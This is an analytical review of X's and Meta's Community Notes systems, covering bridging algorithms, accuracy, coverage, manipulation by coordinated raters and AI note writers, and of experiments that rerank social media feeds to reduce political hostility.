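In November 2025 X introduced another scoring model, which Laprevotte calls the Gaussian scorer. It can display notes with fewer ratings after the main model has first evaluated them. According to a comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X piloted a new scoring method that month in response to criticism that notes appeared too slowly. X also runs separate models for certain topics and groups of users.

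Reaching the 0.40 threshold is therefore no longer the only way for a note to qualify. Of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 that X displayed, only 59.2% met both the helpfulness and viewpoint conditions in Laprevotte's reconstruction of the main model. Some of the others probably met them in X's own calculation, which the reconstruction only approximates, but many must have qualified through the additional models. All of these models still give each rater and each note a single viewpoint number.

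### What the viewpoint line measures

The model finds the division that best explains who disagrees with whom. Bertani and colleagues caution that this division need not be political ideology, but in practice the two are closely related. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied 13 countries and found that the model captured the main polarizing division in each.

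One line may still be too few. Two people can vote for the same party but disagree about whether to trust a public health agency. In 2022, when Twitter had only about 7,000 notes with enough ratings to use, a second line barely improved its predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the test on 55.7 million ratings and found that a second line clearly helped, while a third added almost nothing. The typical error in predicting ratings withheld from the model was 0.377 with no lines, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three.

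The first line separated notes on immigration, elections and guns, and Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as the political divide between left and right. Notes on Ukraine and Covid vaccines had the most extreme positions on the second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

A second line could reflect only the subjects of the notes. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes on Covid and Ukraine, estimated each rater's two positions from eight other subjects, and then predicted how the same raters had rated the removed notes. Adding the second position cut the error from 0.335 to 0.271 for Covid and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine. When they shuffled the second positions among raters, the improvement disappeared. Raters evidently differ in a second way that carries over from one subject to another.

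The evidence that this difference is about trust is weaker. Nobody asked the raters whether they trusted institutions, and the second position in this test correlated only weakly (0.26) with the one in the main analysis. Part of the division may also be regional or linguistic.

The second division, whatever it measures, is strongly related to which notes appear. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second line but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding a second line to X's model would not by itself display the furthest notes, because the two-line model gave them helpfulness scores as low as the one-line model did. X would also have to change what counts as agreement. Requiring agreement across both divisions would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting it across either one would allow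 more notes to appear.

### Whether raters judge independently

The system's test of agreement is informative only if raters give their own opinions. Bertani and colleagues found that after Community Notes adopted the bridging model in 2022, contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, including among people who were active both before and after the change. They think the new model may have encouraged less partisan rating.

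Alimohammadi and colleagues found a similar movement after X introduced Rating Impact later that year, but interpret it less favourably. The share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the middle, from an average distance of 0.52 to 0.41, although both averages had wide margins of error. Because contributors gain status by matching the eventual outcome, some may have started to predict it instead of saying what they thought. Early users shifted more than newcomers, which fits this explanation.

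Neither study had a comparison group that kept the old rules, and it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether someone has become less partisan or more strategic. The difference matters because if people on the smaller side copy the rating they expect to win, the model counts it as agreement across the divide and raises the note's helpfulness score.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose ratings are consistent after the model accounts for their leniency and viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the outcome. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) also propose giving some raters more influence than others, because the current model treats them all equally after accounting for ideology. Under either proposal, a reliable rater who often disagrees with the majority could have more influence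 than one who just follows it.

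## How well Community Notes has worked

Raters from opposing camps can agree on a note that is wrong, and a correct note does little good if it appears after most people have seen the post. Researchers have studied whether notes are accurate and reduce sharing, how many posts get one and how soon, whether displayed notes stay up, and whether organised groups can control which notes are displayed. Most of the evidence concerns X, because X publishes its notes and ratings.

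### Accuracy

Mohammed Saeed and colleagues compared early notes with professional fact-checkers' verdicts and found that they matched far more often than they conflicted, according to Laprevotte. In a 2024 paper by Matthew Allen and colleagues, medical professionals judged 98% of the notes they reviewed about Covid-19 vaccines to be accurate. Vaccines are politically divisive, but claims about them are fairly easy to check against published research, so notes on breaking news may be less reliable.

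There is less evidence that the bridging algorithm itself improved the notes. Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from before Twitter switched from majority voting to bridging in 2022 and half from after. The average helpfulness score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. The evaluators also did not judge whether the notes were true.

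The notes' accuracy depends partly on professional fact-checkers. They are among the sources that published notes on X cite most often, according to the Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, contributors may have fewer reliable pages to cite.

### Effect on sharing

Three teams, led by Yuwei Chuai, Thomas Renault and Isaac Slaughter, estimated that notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that a note reduces reposts by about 50% if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10% if it takes about 48 hours.

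Most notes appear too late to do the most good. A post on X typically gets half of its reposts in about the first six hours, and notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of the engagement. If a note then cuts the remaining 20% by 45% to 62%, it reduces the post's total engagement by only 9% to 12%.

Bertani and colleagues estimate that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one. If the posts that display notes are otherwise typical, notes reduce total sharing of all posts with a proposed note by between 1% and 2%. This rough calculation is consistent with another study by Chuai's team, which used the staggered introduction of Community Notes and found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation. Notes can therefore have a large effect on the posts they reach in time but little effect across the platform.

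### Coverage and speed

X displays about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Raters reject few of the rest. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes in data up to January 2025. Raters had found 7.9% helpful and 4.0% not helpful, and the other 88.1% still needed more ratings.

Some hidden notes were unnecessary or badly written, but many were not. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. In 74% of cases, X never displayed the note. The Board also cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots in Southport, England. The accounts published 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and one received a note.

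The average delay makes the system look slower than it usually is, because a few very late notes can raise an average considerably. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, reports a median of about six hours between the writing of a note and a verdict. That median excludes the time before anyone writes the note, and notes that never get a verdict.

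Professional fact-checking can be slower still. Morgan Wack and colleagues found that during the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check appeared four days after a false narrative began. But once a fact-checker has rated a claim, a platform can label new copies of it automatically. A note has to be approved separately for each post, at least on Meta's platforms, so it loses its speed advantage when people repost the same claim.

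### Notes that disappear

Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status. Notes were more likely to lose it if they were on posts about health or politics, or on posts by influential users or left-leaning authors.

When a note becomes visible, many more people rate it. Chuai and colleagues used past ratings to identify contributors who usually agreed or disagreed with the note's writer, then compared their ratings before and after display. Like-minded contributors became more supportive, while opponents gave more negative ratings. Based on simulations of what would have happened without this reaction, the opponents' ratings accounted for a substantial part of the losses.

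Some notes qualify through a lucky run of early ratings and disappear as more ratings arrive, so not every loss is a failure. But luck doesn't explain as easily why losses are concentrated on political and health posts, where a correction could matter most. The study's data end in July 2024, so the current rate of loss may differ.

### Organised raters

Bridging makes simple vote-stuffing less effective, but it doesn't prevent all manipulation. In simulations by Bao Tran Truong and colleagues, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes it targeted.

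Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, that a group could get a poor note displayed by faking agreement. They examined notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, and estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push as many as 10.7% of them over the threshold. Their test covered only the core scoring model, but X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together, tries to predict which notes will lose their status, and waits for more ratings on notes that have provisionally passed. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X, and the team says X has since added protections against such manipulation.

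The estimate is therefore closer to a worst case for a model without safeguards than to a measure of how often manipulation succeeds on X. The authors have a stake in the system's reputation, but they have access to safeguards that outsiders cannot easily test. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had found no coordinated gaming of its own notes. The Board was not convinced that Meta's safeguards were adequate against a large operation, particularly one that used AI to run many accounts.

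### The price of agreement

Coverage is low partly because notes need approval from both sides, the requirement that makes them credible. Bertani and colleagues describe this as trading coverage for broader agreement.

Some evidence suggests that this approach earns trust. In a study by Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues, people trusted notes more than bare misinformation warnings, largely because the notes explained what was wrong. This supports explanation more than bridging, since a professional fact-checker could write the same text. But in a 2019 survey, about half of Americans said fact-checkers were biased, and a note that both sides have approved is harder to dismiss as biased.

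Community Notes falls short mainly on divisive subjects. In R Street's data, X displayed 8.9% of all human-written notes but only 5.7% of those about politics. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that controversial posts received fewer notes after X began rewarding contributors for matching the final outcome. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue told the Oversight Board that roughly half of the notes it examined concerned "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle. It also said that well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished.

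Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, says the rule gives partisans a veto over accurate notes they dislike. The Oversight Board says, more charitably, that a high threshold protects the system's legitimacy and prevents one group from capturing it. Both descriptions can be true. When no note appears under a post, readers can't tell whether nobody objected to the post or thousands of raters could not agree.

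Laprevotte's precedent rule, which displays a note if its support is at least as strong as that of notes X has displayed before, would ease one part of the problem. Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026:

| | Notes |
|---|---|
| Displayed by X | 91,670 |
| Accepted by the precedent rule | 105,019 |
| Accepted by both | 69,074 |
| Accepted only by the precedent rule | 35,945 |

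Using the rule alongside X's system would have raised the number of displayed notes by 39%, from 10.7% of all notes to 14.9%. Among randomly selected raters, 85.8% of the clear verdicts on the extra notes were "Helpful", slightly below the 90.8% for all the notes X displayed.

The new rule was modestly faster, with a median lead of 0.9 hours on notes that both systems accepted. The average lead was 9.3 hours because some notes avoided very long delays. Over a third of the notes it added had been firmly rejected by X's main model, so the rule also relaxes X's standard of agreement to some extent. The rule would make it harder for organised groups to suppress notes, but in Laprevotte's tests five coordinated accounts could promote 17.7% of the notes they targeted, up from 4.0%.

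A replay also can't show how people would have reacted to the extra notes. Chuai and colleagues' results suggest that displaying them would have drawn hostile ratings that aren't in the historical data. A live trial could show how many of the extra notes would stay on display.

### AI note writers

The automated writers that X has allowed since July 2025 must earn the right to write notes and can lose it, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. R Street compared the two kinds of writer over the following September to March:

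| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share displayed, among notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Share of political notes displayed | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

AI notes succeeded about twice as often as human notes, and they did so in every main subject category. They were longer and always cited a source, while 12% of human notes cited none. But the figures don't prove that AI writers would do better on the same posts. AI writers flagged manipulated media in 39% of their notes, against 13% for humans, and people may agree more readily about a fake image than about a disputed political claim. X also allows AI writers to submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, whereas some human notes argue that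 a post is fine.

The bots did little to ease the main bottleneck, the wait for human raters, so AI notes reached a verdict no faster. R Street argues that directing raters towards the most successful writers could nearly double the number of displayed notes. This assumes that the notes still waiting are as good as those with a verdict, which is doubtful because the notes with a verdict exclude those blocked for one-sided support.

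Automated writers' share of displayed notes nevertheless rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January, Indicator reports, and had passed half by May. Humans kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month during R Street's study, so at that stage the bots were adding to human work rather than replacing it. But in an analysis of 2025, Indicator found that the number of people writing notes each month had fallen by 8.4%, even though the number writing in Japanese grew.

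Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". The success of these notes with raters supports his claim. The risk is that a handful of operators now decide which posts and languages get attention, and that one faulty system can repeat its mistakes many times. Columbia Journalism Review describes a false note that one of the most productive bots wrote about the No Kings protests. People spread a screenshot of the note before raters had finished judging it, so a note can mislead people even if it fails the bridging test.

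### Meta's version

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with notes based on X's published algorithm. On April 7 it stopped adding new fact-check labels in the country and began showing notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025). Unlike X, Meta does not plan to accept notes from bots, although people may use AI to help write them.

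Meta's Community Notes started slowly. In September 2025, Guy Rosen of Meta said that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes and that Meta had published 6% of them, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* (2025). That is about 900 notes. A year later, Meta counted 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July 2026. According to press reports, Meta said only that contributors had "produced" the 50,000 notes, though Mündges takes them to be published notes. If Meta was counting all the notes written, and the publication rate is still 6%, only about 3,000 appeared.

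Meta also says it now labels twice as many US posts a day with notes as it did under fact-checking. Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with 49.3 million pieces of content that carried fact-check labels in the European Union in 2025. Europe's larger market can't explain a thousandfold difference. Most of it probably comes from automatic labelling of copies, which Meta's US claim may leave out. Neither comparison shows which programme corrects more, because that would require US figures for both, counted in the same way.

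Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, tested coverage more directly, using posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. These figures measure overlap with AFP's choices, and Meta's contributors may be correcting other posts. But the Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud, which seem important to correct. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time.

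In a March 2026 opinion on expanding Meta's Community Notes abroad, the Oversight Board expressed doubts about the system. Laprevotte, drawing on this opinion, attributes the doubts to Meta, writing that the company found the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand. Meta had told the Board that its product was at an early stage and that it had limited data, and asked which countries it should leave out. The Board neither endorsed nor opposed expansion. It advised Meta to leave out countries with large disinformation networks, crises or protracted conflicts, and to hold back in repressive countries until it could show that contributors were safe.

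On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Contributors can write and rate notes, but the public can't see them, and fact-checking continues during the test.

TikTok and YouTube have piloted similar features. Selvam and colleagues know of no publicly disclosed bridging algorithms for fact-checking other than X's and Meta's, so outsiders can examine much less at TikTok and YouTube.

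### Why companies kept notes, and the dispute over fact-checking

Community Notes has lasted longer and spread further than most attempts to move away from engagement ranking, probably because it doesn't change that ranking. At Meta, a post that receives a note keeps its place in the feed and its advertising income, whereas a fact-checker's "false" rating could reduce a post's distribution. Notes do discourage sharing, but the studies of X measured reshares rather than visits, so they don't show whether notes make users less likely to return.

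Notes also replace paid work with volunteer work. Renée DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis told the Oversight Board that writing and rating notes amounts to unpaid "data labor" for the platforms. Meta also had a political reason to switch. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), Zuckerberg announced the change days before Donald Trump returned to office and presented it as a return to free expression, in line with Republican criticism of fact-checkers.

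Defenders of notes have a reasonable case, whatever Meta's motives. Contributors can add context to opinions and to politicians' posts, which Meta's fact-checkers could not rate. Notes respond to a post without removing it, and readers can follow the link and judge for themselves. On X, outsiders can also inspect the ratings behind each decision. The Oversight Board accepted that notes could strengthen free expression if they were fast, widespread and well protected.

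Critics object to using notes as a substitute for fact-checking, but few want to abolish them. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations, asked Meta to run both together, and EFCSN (2026), the European network, had made the same request in March. These groups have a financial interest because Meta pays some of their members. But the Oversight Board, which Meta funds, reached a similar view, and the evidence from X supports it, since notes there cover few divisive posts, often arrive late, and frequently cite professional fact-checks.

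Meta says it still plans to replace third-party fact-checking with notes. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reports that once Meta is confident that notes work, it will begin publishing them and start "transitioning our third-party fact checking program". The International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checkers, objected that the test includes places the Board had warned about, such as Venezuela and Nicaragua.

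Meta agreed in June to update the Oversight Board on any criteria it used for expansion (*Community Notes PAO*, 2026). The day after the Latin American announcement, the Oversight Board (2026) said it had not yet received the criteria. It also asked Meta to review how notes had performed in the United States, and to open the data to researchers, before expanding further. Mündges points out that Meta has not said what publication rate, speed or coverage would count as success, or what result would lead it to keep fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

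## Reordering whole feeds to reduce political hostility

Community Notes applies bridging to notes, not to the order of posts. Facebook had already tried a similar signal on the comments below posts. Nieman Lab's *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023) describes the test, which appeared in documents leaked in 2021. Comments with positive engagement from diverse audiences were of higher quality, and users were "much less likely" to report them for bullying, hate or inciting violence. The signal itself partly explains the lower reporting, because people report what they dislike, and fewer people have a reason to report a comment that both sides like.

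According to *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023), Facebook also experimented with what it called "diverse positive motifs", patterns of reactions and replies that helped it identify good conversations. By late 2023, neither Facebook nor X had used bridging to rank its main feed.

In June 2025, X began asking a small number of American Community Notes contributors for feedback on ordinary posts, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). X chose the posts based on early likes and asked contributors, for example, whether a post was funny or helped to unify people on a polarizing subject. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like. The ratings did not affect a post's reach, although X said they might later help it "spotlight" such posts, according to Social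 Media Today. The pilot was still running in late July, when X thanked the contributors in an update quoted in The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts*.

A feed mixes politics with subjects almost everyone likes, such as pets. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that using bridging to rank a whole feed, by rewarding approval from both sides, could fill it with cat memes and do nothing for political debate. This problem hardly arises with notes, which all do the same job. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues tested a simple version of bridging on data about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. The highest-ranked links came from better sources, but the method could also push down links about controversial topics. Milli and colleagues suggest that a system ranking many topics at once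 may have to take the topic into account.

A ranking can also aim to reduce hostility by scoring the text of each post, without counting anyone's approval. Scoring text became much easier once language models could judge tone and argument. Most experiments on whole feeds have worked this way.

### Demoting hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the "For You" feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published a later version in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

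The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds, and that group saw 91% fewer of them than its control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts to people's feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The intervals are wide, but the effects went in opposite directions, which is consistent with hostile posts being the cause. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few are likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

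When asked in the feed, participants also reported less anger, by about 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by about 4. The survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions, so this effect was probably brief. The experiment also doesn't show how long the warmer feelings lasted, because participants answered the final survey the day after it ended.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, sessions, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect would be small. Their figures don't support such a firm conclusion. People who saw less hostility liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% among controls, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, likes fell by 16% and reposts by 38%. A company can't tell from an experiment of this size whether such a change would lose it much engagement.

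### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a larger and longer study. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose rankings that might improve relations between opposing groups, and a panel of experts judged the entries. The team tested three of the proposals and two rankings of its own on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. All 9,386 participants installed a browser extension and kept it for at least a week.

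| Ranking | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments whose text showed qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and compassion |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down text with insults, threats, moral outrage and similar qualities |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed |
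| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a Republican defending abortion rights |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value |

A control group kept each platform's own ranking, with the same short delay in loading.

The two "Uprank" rankings used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped to fund the study. Despite their name, they don't measure whether opposing groups approve of a post. The version that also demotes hostile text calculates

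Score = constructive qualities − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where each term is an average of several classifiers' scores. Divisive persuasion covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Suppose a post about a hospital closure tells a moving personal story but blames the other party for it in abusive terms. If it scores 0.6 for constructive qualities, 0.6 for divisive persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, its total is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A plainer post with scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0 gets 0.35 and ranks higher. Uprank Bridging, which uses only the constructive qualities, would put the abusive post first.

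Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to Community Notes, but it relied on predicted rather than actual approval. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Republican and the average Democrat would find each post. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both to qualify, and the lower score determined how likely the system was to choose it. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats.

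### What the rankings changed

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combined the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. This effect is small but typical of ranking changes.

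The table shows the change for each ranking. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, the last three columns are in minutes a day, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
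| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Pooled, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

All five rankings were estimated to reduce polarization, but only two of the reductions were statistically significant individually. The study was too small to distinguish the rankings from one another, so these results don't show that only those two work.

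Diverse Approval had no significant effect on polarization and cut time on X by half a minute a day. This is discouraging for extending the method of Community Notes to feeds, but the test was weak. The language model's predictions of what people value may have been wrong, and a score of 3 out of 5 is a modest standard. The replacement posts may also have been dull. The team had said in the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their plans before a trial, that it would replace political posts with similar ones. Instead, it drew replacements for all users from one pool, made up largely of posts by news outlets, civil society organisations and politicians, without considering each user's interests.

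User experience got slightly worse. The index covered whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something "bad for the world", the phrase Facebook had used in its 2020 survey. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Both inserted posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts they might have wanted. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary of the results, adds that the team had no chance to test the rankings on users beforehand, and that news about the other side may simply be "a downer".

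The study found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. The estimate for well-being, −0.003 standard deviations, is precise enough that an average change of more than about 0.04 in either direction is unlikely. The result for news knowledge is more surprising, since even Add News did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. But each survey included only five headlines, so it could easily have missed what people learned about other subjects. Participants did report 1.7 points more trust in other people on a 100-point scale.

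### How firm is the fall in polarization?

Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance. If ten independent outcomes are tested at the 5% level and there are no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. The strictest common correction would require a p-value below 0.005 for each outcome. The fall in polarization would not pass that test, but the decline in user experience would, which makes it the study's most secure survey finding.

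The 1.5-point change on the thermometer is not significant at the 5% level on its own. The change in the whole index among people who did not use X before the experiment (−0.015) is not significant either. That group was smaller, so the result doesn't prove that the effect came only from X, but the evidence for an effect on Facebook and Reddit is weak.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point result with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X. But Piccardi's team measured warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 points also include feelings about people's own party. In the Challenge, people seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts. If the thermometer ratings followed the same pattern, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.75 degrees.

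Both "Uprank" rankings began on September 6, while the others began on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on October 21. The final survey was in mid-January, so it measured attitudes after roughly three to four months of changed feeds rather than six. That is still far longer than a week, and long enough for much of the novelty to have worn off.

### "Without sacrificing engagement"

The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". This is true of X, where people spent more time and took more actions such as liking and sharing, but not of Facebook or Reddit. The losses are small in minutes because participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browsers that the extension monitored. As percentages, the published changes in time spent are roughly −7% on Facebook, +11% on X and −11% on Reddit.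 By comparison, hiding like counts reduced time spent on Instagram by only 0.3%.

Across the three platforms combined, the fall was about 2%, which is not quite statistically significant. For the two rankings that reduced polarization, the combined change was close to zero. But the platforms belong to different companies, so Facebook gains nothing when its users spend more time on X.

Another problem with the pooled figures for time is that they match the supplement's results for the two "Uprank" rankings alone, to within about a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of all five rankings would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The statistical method probably explains the match. It compares people on the same date who are the same number of days from their starting date, and it assigned most of the control group the September start of the "Uprank" rankings. The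 rankings that began in October would then have had hardly any comparable controls. The polarization estimate comes from a different method and does seem to reflect all five rankings. The paper's main claim therefore combines this fall in polarization with a change in time that seems to describe only two of them.

The extension worked only in desktop browsers. People could still see the ordinary feed on their phones, which probably weakened any effect on their attitudes. The figures for time spent are also harder to interpret, because someone who disliked the new feed could have switched to the phone app, and the study would have recorded this as lost time even though the person was still using the platform.

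Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for inclusion and 3,739 answered the final survey. Those who left early can't have been reacting to the new rankings, because everyone had the ordinary feed for at least the first two weeks. Later, people with changed feeds were no more likely to miss the surveys than the controls. Dropout is therefore unlikely to have created a false difference between the groups, but the people who stayed may not resemble ordinary users.

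The researchers left advertisements where they were and had no data on revenue, so the study can't show what a platform would earn. Like the earlier experiments on individual users, it also can't show how people who write posts would respond. The team expects a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because politicians and journalists would gain by being constructive and less polarized users would share less polarizing material. Tech Policy Press similarly criticized the 2020 election experiments for not testing whether engagement ranking encourages people to produce divisive content. But writers could learn to game the new system. Ovadya and Thorburn ask what "bridging-bait" would look like, and one possibility is an attack disguised with a personal story and a polite question.

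### Hiding toxic posts and mental health

Three members of the Challenge team also worked on a trial that gives more reason for caution. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used an extension that hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks if Jigsaw's classifier estimated that at least a third of people would call them toxic. The toxic share of what people saw fell from 7.75% to 0.05%.

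People whose feeds had been cleaned reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression than the controls. The difference was 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12.1 percentage points relative to the controls. That increase is surprisingly large, because if symptoms followed a bell curve, shifting everyone by 0.15 standard deviations would push only about 5% of people over the threshold for moderate symptoms. Either the harm was concentrated among people already close to the threshold, or chance inflated the figure.

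Half the trial's control group had a similar amount of content hidden at random, and their symptoms did not get worse. The effect therefore seems to come from removing toxic posts in particular, rather than from gaps in the feed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the reason is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. People can learn what their friends are arguing about even from an angry post. In support of this, the effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal accounts, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised around topics. The filter also removed more angry posts from people's own political side than from the other side. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts favoured the user's party, 11% favoured the other, and the rest were unclear.

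The evidence on loneliness is weaker than the evidence on symptoms. It comes from 342 survey responses, or about 171 people surveyed twice, all in the second of the trial's two waves. Adding later answers from the first wave reduces the estimate to 0.21. The whole analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although the filter did not make people more likely to drop out. The researchers did not measure engagement because they had no record of what participants did before the filter began.

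This result is hard to reconcile with the Challenge. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic left well-being unchanged, and its margin of error rules out a decline of 0.15 standard deviations. The two studies used different questionnaires, and a well-being scale may miss symptoms of anxiety. It may also matter whether a platform demotes hostile posts or hides them. The Challenge left toxic posts further down the feed, where people could still find them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or treating posts from friends more leniently than those from influencers. Nobody has compared hiding with demotion in the same experiment.

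### Who decides that less hostility is the right aim?

Facebook faced this question well before these experiments. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) describes Common Ground, a task force that worked on polarization in 2017 and 2018 with the support of Chris Cox, then the chief product officer. Its work raised the question of whether Facebook should give engagement such priority. Rosen (2020) replied in *Investments to Fight Polarization* that the newspaper had relied on a couple of isolated ideas that Facebook had decided against, and had ignored dozens of changes informed by the company's research. The two accounts disagree about how much Facebook did, but in both, the company's managers made the decision.

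Supporters of bridging say they don't want to suppress disagreement. Ovadya and Thorburn describe the goal as better conflict, in which people understand and respect those they still oppose. They also argue that any system for directing attention will reward or punish such behaviour to some extent, so keeping the present ranking is also a choice. This argument is a good answer to the claim that platforms should stay neutral, but it doesn't settle what they should demote.

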